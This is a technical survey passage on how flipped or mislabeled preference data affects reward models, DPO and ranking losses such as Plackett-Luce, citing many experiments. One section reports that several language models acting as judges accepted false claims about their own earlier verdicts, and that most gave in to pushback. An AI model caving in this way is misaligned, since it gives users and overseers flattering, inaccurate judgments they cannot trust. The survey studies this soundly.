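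Confidence fell more visibly than accuracy. As Shen and colleagues added flips, the predicted win probabilities moved closer to 0.5 on every dataset and at every model size, so the models became less certain rather than confidently wrong. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged responses, this improved calibration. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086 at 30% flips, presumably because the model trained without added flips had been overconfident.

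*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar results when it trained reward models on graded preference labels and replaced some of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half random, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them random. A random label favors the better response about half the time, so 50% random labels correspond to only about 25% flips.

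### Swapped choices that annotators did not notice

Wu first studied human labelers, having 50 online participants each judge 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. After some of their choices, Wu showed them a single response on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. On four of the 20 trials, this was the response they had rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness" and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces.

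Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so they missed 91%. In 42 of the missed cases, the explanation drew on the response they had rejected. In 69, it described the one they had originally chosen, as if they had not read the new page closely. The other 71 explanations were too vague to match to either response.

The 91% measures how often people overlook a wrong record, not how often wrong records occur. The experiment suggests that asking annotators to explain a recorded choice would catch few recording errors. However, its setup differs from ordinary annotation, where people seldom write explanations and often keep both responses in view. Large-scale recording errors do happen. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after release.

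AI judges are not a safe replacement for human annotators. Wu calmly but falsely told fifteen language models that they had preferred the other response. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Some of the nine seem to have resisted by rereading their earlier reasoning. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 first give a verdict without reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models gave in even more often to open disagreement. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

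### Why accuracy can hold up while margins collapse

Wu then flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), for one epoch each. The test set stayed the same. The average margin between the recorded winner and loser fell to half its original size with 16.3% of pairs flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

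DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of comparisons flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to chance.

The shrinkage calculation roughly matches DeBERTa's result. If flips act on each margin separately, a small margin should halve when 25% of comparisons are flipped, and a margin of 3 should halve at about 15%. Gemma's figure is above this range. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models of different designs are not enough to establish this.

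Accuracy and margins respond so differently because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. If a margin falls from 2 to 0.5, the reward model still picks the same winner. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in accuracy. At 10% flips, Wu's corrupted model disagreed with the clean one on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy dropped by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two clean training runs would also disagree on some pairs. Wrong labels in the test set further reduce the measured drop in accuracy. If 20% of the test labels are flipped, a true drop of 10 points shows up as a drop of 6.

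Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the margins, so shrinkage weakens it directly. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but a reward model trained on finite data also has random errors in them. When flips shrink the real differences and these errors stay the same size, more responses end up in the wrong order. Suppose the scores and the true quality of responses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Then

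$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho, \qquad \text{best-of-}N\text{ gain} = \rho \times \text{gain with perfect scores}.$$

DeBERTa's accuracy fell from about 67%, which corresponds to $\rho = 0.52$, to about 63%, or $\rho = 0.39$, at 30% flips. By this estimate, a drop of 4.5 points in accuracy removes about a quarter of the benefit of best-of-N sampling. Accuracy looks stable mainly because people read it on a scale from 0 to 100, although random guessing already scores 50.

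Wu tested best-of-N sampling directly. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Reward models trained on corrupted labels selected the best of up to 64 responses, and a clean reward model, trained on uncorrupted labels, scored the selections. The benefit shrank as corruption increased. Selection by a clean reward model raised the score by 0.335, while selection by a model trained with 50% of labels flipped raised it by essentially nothing. The scoring model came from the same experiment, which probably favors the less corrupted models.

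Yet every corrupted model scored its selected responses higher as N increased. This would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually larger than the highest of four. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores would see steady improvement even when the selected responses were no better than randomly chosen ones. Wu also found that length predicted the scores better as corruption increased. The rank correlation reached 0.39 at 50% flips, so even a model trained on random labels ordered responses partly by length.

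Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model under annotation errors, using best-of-N sampling. Simulated annotators labeled 40,000 pairs, with 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. A Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, it did worse than an ordinary classifier trained to predict separately whether each response won or lost.

### Random flips against targeted flips

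Wu also chose which labels to flip by margin, flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest margins in one condition and the 30% with the smallest in another. Flipping the largest-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model when the smallest-margin pairs were flipped, compared with 23% when the largest-margin pairs were flipped.

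The gradient calculation predicts the opposite, that flipping a clear pair does more harm on average than flipping a close one. Suppose the true margins follow a normal distribution, all labels start out correct, and the score is linear in features that vary equally in every direction. At the first training step all the model's margins are zero, so every label has equal weight in the gradient, and each pair contributes to the correct direction in proportion to its true margin. The clearest 30% of pairs then supply 58% of the useful signal and the closest 30% supply 7%. Flipping the closest 30% would leave 86% of the signal, while flipping the clearest 30% would leave −17%, so the model would start by learning the preferences backwards.

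A real network is not linear, and targeted flips may affect it differently from random ones. Flipping every close pair leaves no correct labels of that kind to counteract the wrong ones, so a network could learn a consistent but false rule for fine distinctions. That could explain why flipping close pairs does more damage than the linear calculation predicts, but it does not explain why flipping clear pairs does so little damage.

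The way Wu picked the pairs makes the result harder to interpret. Wu does not say which model estimated the margins, and a small margin can mean either that the responses are equally good or that the model failed to distinguish them. If the margin is signed (recorded winner minus recorded loser), the lowest values belong to pairs where the model scored the recorded loser higher, and many of those labels may already be wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength hurt the reward model, and that flipping their labels helped. If Wu's lowest-margin pairs were like these, flipping them should have helped too.

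Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, so they knew exactly which labels were wrong. They compared random flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs. One raised a temperature to make the reward model's choices less predictable, and the other added normally distributed errors to its scores. All three did about the same harm to a model trained with DPO when the rates of wrong labels were equal. This matches neither Wu's result nor the gradient calculation, which predicts that random flips do more harm.

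Wu's experiment therefore needs to be repeated with pairs chosen by known true scores before anyone concludes that an error on a close pair does more harm than one on a clear pair. Close pairs may still do more harm overall, because annotators mislabel them more often.

### How much extra data makes up for flips

Flips weaken the average signal in the labels but leave their random scatter about the same. For close pairs, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the signal by $1-2\varepsilon$. The random error in an average over $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so restoring the original precision takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels:

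| Flip rate | Signal left | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

Several experiments find little damage up to about 30% flipped comparisons and then a steep decline, because the amount of data needed rises faster and faster with the flip rate. A dataset with six times as many comparisons as clean labels would require can tolerate 30% flips, but tolerating 40% takes 25 times as many, and few datasets are that large.

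Im and Li prove a result of this form in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. They study DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps, since developers seldom train until the loss stops falling. In their setting there are two kinds of prompt, each with its own correct answer. The model's internal representations of each kind cluster around a direction, and a parameter $\gamma$ measures how tightly. They define risk as the share of new examples on which the trained model's margin has the wrong sign. If the two clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the risk is at most

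$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{as long as}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the dimension of the representations and $c$ a constant.

The bound on the risk requires the flip rate $\varepsilon$ to be below a threshold, but it is otherwise the same with flips as without them. This threshold approaches 50% as the dataset grows. For less concentrated data, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, apart from logarithmic factors. As the flip rate nears 50%, the average risk rises approximately linearly to one half.

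Im and Li checked these predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that test for particular traits in an AI. The model's representations of the two kinds of statement were farther apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions", and its test accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and tolerated more flips, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated fewer.

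The theorem supports the general pattern but gives no safe flip rate for a real dataset, because its condition contains an unspecified constant. The task is also much simpler than ordinary preference training, where responses are long and differ in many ways. And the guarantee allows margins to shrink a great deal, because risk depends only on their sign.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the quality of selected responses grows with the number of comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward and labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and much smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then used each small model for best-of-N sampling, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward it reached at any N. Too large an N can lower the true reward because it favors responses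 that the small model overrates. The paper's theory predicts that the highest true reward grows with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

They repeated the experiment with labels drawn at random from a Bradley-Terry model, so that 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions. The square-root-logarithmic curve still fitted well. It explained 95.1% of the variation in the peak for the smallest reward model, compared with 99.2% without noise, and 96.3% for the next size up, compared with 98.9% without noise.

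This shows that noise preserved the shape of the curve, but the noise could still have done harm, because a curve can fit equally well at a lower level of reward. The only noise in the labels was also the upsets that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, mostly on close pairs, rather than flips of the kind that Wu added.

Slow growth with data does have a useful consequence. By the calculation in the table, 300,000 comparisons with 30% random flips carry about as much information as 48,000 clean ones. That is a loss of 84% of the data, but it lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 8%. (The loss in reward also depends on constants that Aouad and colleagues fitted to each model.)

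### DPO compared with a separate reward model

In DPO, the flipped comparisons train the language model directly. Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarize posts and hold helpful conversations, then measured how often its outputs beat those of the same model before DPO. Below 30% wrong labels, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% wrong labels but made it worse at 50%.

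A stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) for diverging from the reference model did not protect against the noise and sometimes made the results worse. This makes sense if flips mainly shrink margins, since a larger $\beta$ shrinks them further.

Results from other experiments conflict on how sensitive DPO is to flips. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate against a fixed competitor on a planning task fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, where the chance of a flip depended on the pair, DPO and a related method, SimPO, were the most sensitive of the methods tested. Accuracy also fell faster on the dataset with larger gaps between chosen and rejected responses. That seems to conflict with Im and Li's finding that well-separated data tolerate more flips, but the models started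 from a much higher accuracy on that dataset, so it had more room to fall.

The most direct comparison with reward models comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They trained both on the same data, starting from the same two language models. For the reward model, they generated 20 responses and kept the one it scored highest. For DPO, they used the trained model's own response. GPT-5 then compared each result with the output of the model before preference training. The win rates at 0%, 20% and 40% added flips were:

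| Language model and data | Reward model, best of 20 | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 80.0%, 78.3%, 69.7% | 85.4%, 80.4%, 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR summaries | 79.4%, 76.4%, 69.1% | 72.2%, 64.6%, 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 63.4%, 55.5%, 43.9% | 75.4%, 68.2%, 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR summaries | 81.3%, 76.2%, 63.3% | 73.9%, 65.4%, 54.5% |

With 40% of comparisons flipped, DPO lost more points than the reward model in three of the four settings. The exception was Qwen on HH-RLHF, where the reward model did so badly that its picks lost to ordinary outputs more often than they won. On average, DPO lost 17.1 points and the reward model lost 14.5. With 20% flipped, the average losses were 7.1 and 4.4 points.

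DPO therefore seems somewhat more vulnerable, but the comparison is not quite fair to it. Choosing the best of 20 responses shifts the language model's distribution of responses only moderately, by at most about 2.0 nats of KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). DPO has no such limit and may have shifted the distribution further, in which case wrong labels could have done more harm.

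A full reinforcement learning run would also optimize against the reward model more strongly than best-of-20 does. Pan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning amplifies the reward model's errors, because the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Wang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their results favor a reward model with best-of-20 over DPO but leave open whether that advantage would remain after a full run.

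## Rankings: how one misplaced response spreads through a list

An annotator who ranks four responses settles six pairwise comparisons, so a single misplaced response can make several of them wrong. How much this harms the scores depends on the training loss. Some developers split the ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each, while others fit the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model.

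### Counting the flipped pairs

A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. If an annotator places one response $m$ positions too high, its pairs with the $m$ responses it passed are reversed, and all other pairs keep their correct order. Swapping two neighbors therefore flips one pair, and moving the last response to the top flips $K-1$.

| Mistake | Flipped pairs, 4 responses | Flipped pairs, 9 responses |
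|---|---|---|
| Two neighbors swapped | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 36 (3%) |
| Last response placed first | 3 of 6 (50%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |
| Whole ranking reversed | 6 of 6 (100%) | 36 of 36 (100%) |

Unlike random flips, the flips from a misplaced response all involve that response and all move its score in the same direction. Suppose each of D's three pairs has a 10% chance of being flipped. If the flips are independent, all three pairs are flipped in one list out of a thousand. If the flips happen only when the annotator mistakenly puts D first, all three are flipped in one list out of ten. The average effect on D's score is the same in both cases, but its variance is three times as large in the second.

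These errors are also harder to detect. Six separate comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, only 24 of which are consistent with a ranking. If an annotator judges the pairs one at a time and gets only A versus D wrong, the labels form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so checking for cycles won't reveal a mistake in one.

### How InstructGPT grouped the pairs

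OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the company trained its reward model on every pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 33,207 training prompts, which would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Shuffling these pairs together caused the rapid overfitting mentioned earlier, and it also spreads the errors from a misplaced response over several updates. In a list of nine, the wrongly promoted response appears in eight wrong examples during one pass, which gives the network eight chances to memorize the error.

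*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the remedy, which was to keep all pairs from one prompt in the same batch and average their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big).$$

Each prompt then contributes one update, and prompts with more responses no longer dominate the loss. Without the averaging, a list of nine responses would contribute six times as many terms to the loss as a list of four.

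In the running example, suppose the annotator records D, A, B, C instead of A, B, C, D. This flips three pairs, each with an error influence of size 1 on both its responses, whatever the current scores. The summed influence is $-3$ on D and $+1$ on each of A, B and C, so the error pushes D's score up and the others down. The average over all six pairs is $-0.5$ on D and about $+0.17$ on each of the others. When the last of $K$ responses is placed first, the averaged influence on that response has size $2/K$. In a list of nine, this is about 0.22, compared with 8 for the sum.

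Averaging is useful when lists differ in length, because it stops a mistake in a long list from counting for more than a mistake in a short one. If all the lists have four responses, averaging only divides the whole loss by six, which weakens the correct rankings as much as the wrong ones. This is equivalent to lowering the learning rate, and makes almost no difference with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

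### The Plackett-Luce loss, stage by stage

The Plackett-Luce loss is the negative logarithm of the recorded ranking's probability, with one term for each stage, or pick. If $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the current scores in the order the annotator recorded, it is

$$\ell_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[-s_k + \log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}\Big].$$

At each stage, the gradient for a response that is still available equals its probability of being the next pick, minus 1 if the annotator did pick it. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the recorded order D, A, B, C, the stages contribute the following, where a positive number means a push downward:

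| Stage | Still available | Pick | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | D | +0.64 | +0.24 | +0.09 | −0.97 |
| 2 | A, B, C | A | −0.33 | +0.24 | +0.09 | |
| 3 | B, C | B | | −0.27 | +0.27 | |
| Total, wrong ranking | | | +0.31 | +0.21 | +0.45 | −0.97 |
| Total, correct ranking | | | −0.36 | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| Error influence | | | +0.67 | +0.31 | +0.38 | −1.36 |

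The model gave D only a 3% chance of being picked first, so the first stage pushes D up with almost full strength. It also pushes A down by 0.64, because A was the likely winner. In the second stage the annotator correctly prefers A to B and C, which offsets about half of the downward push on A. The third stage similarly offsets some of the downward push on B, but on a smaller scale. The influence of $-1.36$ on D combines the wrong upward push of 0.97 with the missed downward push of 0.39 that D would have received in last place.

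The influence hardly grows with the length of the list if the model already separates the responses well. For nine responses whose scores are spaced one point apart, placing the last one first has an influence of 1.41. When the scores are equal, as at the start of DPO training, the influence rises from 1.83 for four responses to 2.72 for nine.

### Which loss suffers more

For the same mistake, D's error influence is 3 with summed pairs, 1.36 with Plackett-Luce and 0.5 with averaged pairs, but this order depends on normalization. Averaging divides the pairwise loss by its six pairs, and it is just as reasonable to divide the Plackett-Luce loss by its three stages. That lowers 1.36 to 0.45, which makes Plackett-Luce look the safest of the three.

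A fairer test is how far a mistake moves the fitted scores. Suppose $n$ annotators rank the same four responses, all following the Plackett-Luce model, and one correct ranking is replaced by a wrong one. To first order, the shift in the scores is the error influence divided by the curvature of the loss. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes both by the same factor, so summing and averaging give the same answer:

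| Mistake | Margin | Split into pairs | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swapped | A over B | −3.4/n | −3.1/n |
| B and C swapped | B over C | −3.0/n | −3.3/n |
| C and D swapped | C over D | −3.4/n | −4.7/n |
| D placed first | A over D | −10.5/n | −7.2/n |

The worst mistake does about two thirds as much damage under Plackett-Luce as it does when the ranking is split into pairs. Swapping neighbors near the top of the list does similar damage under both methods, but swapping the bottom two, C and D, does more under Plackett-Luce. Plackett-Luce gets most of its information about C and D from the last stage, because annotators seldom pick either of them earlier, while splitting also uses their comparisons with A and B.

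These numbers come from one set of scores and assume that each response has its own free score, but they suggest that the better loss depends on the kind of mistakes annotators make. Plackett-Luce should do better if annotators sometimes misplace a response badly, and splitting should do better if they mostly confuse adjacent responses near the bottom of the ranking.

### What theory says about splitting

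In statistics, splitting is called "rank breaking", as in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019). In *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (2023), Han and Xu trace the technique to a 2013 paper by Azari Soufiani and colleagues.

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent, although they are not. With enough rankings, the pairwise fit still finds the correct scores if annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model. That model satisfies Luce's choice axiom, which *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) calls independence of irrelevant alternatives, so one response ranks above another as often as Bradley-Terry predicts.

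Wrongly treating pairs from the same ranking as independent makes the reward estimate somewhat less precise. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that splitting rankings into pairs and fitting whole rankings both converge to the true reward, but that fitting whole rankings gives a lower variance once there are many rankings. They present this result as both a justification of InstructGPT's method and a way to improve on it.

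In the running example, splitting needs only about 10% more rankings than Plackett-Luce to estimate the margin between A and D with the same precision. The variance of the fitted margin is about $7.7/n$ with splitting and $7.0/n$ with Plackett-Luce. It would be $5.3/n$ if each ranking were replaced by six independent comparisons. By this measure, the six pairs from one ranking provide only about as much information as four independent pairs, so a developer who counts pairs will overestimate the effective size of the dataset.

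The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The reward is a linear function of fixed features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a network, whereas InstructGPT's training could change the features too.
- Annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, so the only errors are the upsets that the model itself predicts. The proof does not cover an annotator who puts D first through carelessness.
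- Lists are short. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people to compare no more than seven options, which is fewer than InstructGPT's maximum of nine.

The advantage is also proved only in the limit of many rankings. For a finite number, their error bound for whole rankings has a factor of $K^2$ that the bound for splitting lacks. They think this factor comes from a loose proof rather than a real weakness of using whole rankings.

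Han and Xu study both approaches for items that appear in many lists of different lengths, as horses do in races. They show that the estimates converge as the number of items grows, and they describe a trade-off between precision and computation. They also find a problem that pairwise data mostly avoid: two items that often appear in the same lists have correlated estimates, and this correlation need not vanish as the data grow. Responses to one prompt are an extreme case, since they usually appear together in one list and in no others.

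Developers can restore independence by discarding some of the pairs. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) describes splitting a ranking so that no item appears in more than one pair. Four responses then yield two pairs instead of six, such as A with B and C with D. Wrongly placing D first flips one of these two pairs, instead of three of the six. The proportion is still half, but the mistake no longer affects several pairs at once.

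### Comparisons on ordinary rankings

The two losses perform similarly in experiments without added errors. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, trained three language models on rankings of five responses, using either ordinary DPO on pairs or its Plackett-Luce version. They measured the rank correlation between each trained model's implied order and the target order. Compared with pairwise DPO, Plackett-Luce raised the correlation from 0.100 to 0.113 for one model, 0.042 to 0.047 for another and 0.448 to 0.453 for the third. The second difference is about the size of the standard errors, while the other two are well above them.

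This test favored Plackett-Luce in two ways. Both methods ran for the same number of optimization steps, but DPO may have trained on fewer rankings because each ranking of five responses contains ten pairs. Haldar and colleagues also had a reward model score the responses and kept only rankings with clear score gaps between adjacent responses. This removed most near-ties, where Plackett-Luce handles mistakes no better than splitting the ranking into pairs does.

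Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared the losses in simulated robotics. GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can interpret images, ranked three, four or five images by how far a robot arm had progressed with a task. These rankings were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the robot. Across three tasks and three list lengths, splitting had the higher average success rate in six of nine comparisons and Plackett-Luce in three. The largest gap was on a button-pressing task with five-image lists, where the success rates were 26% for Plackett-Luce and 7% for splitting. This gap was far from statistically significant after a correction for the nine comparisons ($p = 0.405$). Five runs per setting may have been too few to detect a moderate difference in either direction.

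The same paper summarizes work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that a method based on splitting required less computation than Plackett-Luce and performed better in practice on the same rankings.

### Ties forced into an order

Strict rankings can introduce errors even when the annotator makes none. Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at a math problem, and five are correct. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 contain one correct and one incorrect answer. The other 13 are ties, but a strict ranking has to put one response first in each. If the order of tied responses is random, these comparisons add noise without favoring either response on average. If the order follows a pattern, such as listing longer answers first, a model trained on the ranking can learn that pattern.

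Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, propose a loss that drops comparisons between tied responses. It contrasts each response only with those in strictly worse groups, using a Plackett-Luce choice at each step. They tested it on math and programming problems where an automatic check determined how good each attempt was. All methods used eight attempts per problem:

| Method | GSM8K (school math) | MATH-500 (competition math) | APPS (programming) |
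|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst attempt | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| Strict Plackett-Luce ranking | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Ties left out | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

A strict ranking of all eight attempts did barely better than a single pair on two of the three tests. Leaving out ties added 3.6 to 5.1 points. Some of this gain may come from the way the new loss weights comparisons, since it also compares every correct attempt with all the incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues did not test the method on noisy human preferences, where it is much harder to know which responses are tied.

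### Rankings corrupted on purpose

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, provide the most direct evidence on mistakes in rankings. They used UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, and corrupted a chosen share of the training rankings in one of two ways. To create near-tie errors, they swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores. To create top-rank errors, they moved a lower-ranked response to first place. They left the test rankings unchanged.

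Their main measure was Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for one no better than chance and −1 for a reversed one. The robust rows in this table refer to a modified Plackett-Luce loss, explained below:

| Model and loss | Clean | Near-tie, 40% of lists | Near-tie, all lists | Top-rank, 40% of lists | Top-rank, all lists |
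|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, DPO | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Plackett-Luce | 0.288 | 0.268 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, robust | 0.276 | 0.274 | 0.262 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 0.316 | 0.291 | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-8B, Plackett-Luce | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3-8B, robust | 0.347 | 0.356 | 0.327 | 0.329 | 0.146 |
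| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 0.239 | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.199 | −0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Plackett-Luce | 0.251 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.214 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, robust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.251 | 0.232 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 0.333 | 0.365 | – | 0.138 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Plackett-Luce | 0.390 | 0.368 | – | 0.341 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, robust | 0.380 | 0.370 | – | 0.356 | – |

With top-rank errors in every list, Plackett-Luce scored higher than DPO on all three models tested. On Qwen3-8B, Plackett-Luce scored 0.103 and DPO scored 0.039. Plackett-Luce had also led on clean data, 0.362 to 0.316, so the drops were close, at 0.259 for Plackett-Luce and 0.277 for DPO. The drops differed more on the smaller models. Qwen3-0.6B lost 0.169 with Plackett-Luce and 0.262 with DPO, and Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 0.200 and 0.255, respectively.

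Small differences in this table mean little. Wu and colleagues report two clean results for the same model and the same version of their robust loss that differ by 0.023. Qwen2.5-7B even improved by 0.032 under DPO when 40% of its lists had near-tie errors. The gap of 0.018 between the two drops for Qwen3-8B is smaller than both of these figures, while the gap of 0.093 for Qwen3-0.6B is larger.

When 40% of lists had top-rank errors, the results varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.195 with DPO and only 0.049 with Plackett-Luce, the most striking result in favor of whole rankings. But Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, lost less with DPO (0.014) than with Plackett-Luce (0.041), and the two smallest models lost about the same with either. The Qwen2.5-7B result is isolated and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

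Near-tie errors did little harm with either loss, even when every list had one. The drop was 0.030 to 0.037 with DPO and 0.015 to 0.044 with Plackett-Luce. This is unsurprising because each error flips only one of six pairs, the one whose order matters least.

The steep fall in scores between 40% and 100% top-rank errors is what we would expect if the promoted response were always the worst of the four. At 40%, its three pairs would be wrong in 40% of lists, so the correct order would still have a majority. At 100%, they would be wrong in every list, and a model that learned the corrupted rankings perfectly would score exactly 0, because half the pairs in each list would be wrong. If the promoted response were instead picked at random from the lower three, each pair would still be in the right order in two thirds of lists even at 100%, and models trained with either loss should have scored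 much higher. The low scores therefore suggest that most of the promoted responses came from near the bottom.

Wu and colleagues attribute the severity of top-rank errors to the early stages dominating the Plackett-Luce loss. But in the running example, swapping A and B at the top moved the fitted scores no further than swapping C and D at the bottom, which suggests that severity depends instead on how far a response is from its correct rank.

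The comparison with DPO also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting rankings into pairs, because some of Plackett-Luce's advantage may come from using more of each ranking. Each list contains six pairs, but the DPO baseline used comparisons between a chosen and a rejected response, which may be fewer. If every chosen response is one that the corruption promoted, the baseline loses the correct comparisons among the other responses, which Plackett-Luce keeps in its later stages.

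### Mixing in the worst-case ranking

The robust loss assumes that the recorded ranking might be wrong and asks how bad the loss could then be. Let $\rho$ be the largest share of probability that the true ranking could place on orders other than the recorded one. The worst case gives

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{all rankings}}\ell_{\text{PL}}.$$

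Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking, the one with the maximum loss, puts the lowest score first and the highest last. Sorting the responses by score is therefore enough to find it, without checking all $K!$ rankings (24 for four responses, 362,880 for nine). The Plackett-Luce loss includes the same sum of scores for every ranking, so only the logarithms differ, and these are largest when the high-scoring responses stay available until the end. In the running example, the worst ranking is D, C, B, A, with a loss of 7.16 compared with 1.16 for the correct one.

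The extra term does not depend on the annotator's ranking, so it is the same whether that ranking is correct or wrong. At the same scores, it only multiplies the error's influence by $1-\rho$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the influence on D falls from 1.36 to 1.29. Most of the protection must therefore come from the term's effect on the scores themselves. Because the worst-case ranking always opposes the model's current order, the term pulls the scores together and penalizes high confidence in any ranking, right or wrong.

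With $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss beat plain Plackett-Luce in all 14 corrupted conditions and did slightly worse on clean data for all four models. Many of the gains are too small to trust individually, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. When every list had a top-rank error, the largest gains were only about 0.04, which left the models far below their scores with clean data. On RewardBench, the models trained on clean rankings did about as well with the robust loss as without it, averaging 62.6% against 61.2% for Qwen3-0.6B and about 62.0% for both versions of Qwen3-8B.

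Too much correction lowers the score. With near-tie errors in 40% of lists, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.274 at $\rho = 0.05$, 0.247 at 0.20 and 0.103 at 0.50. It scored −0.053 at $\rho = 1$, where the loss does not depend on the annotator's ranking. For Qwen3-8B with top-rank errors in every list, even $\rho = 0.10$ was worse than no correction (0.076 against 0.103).

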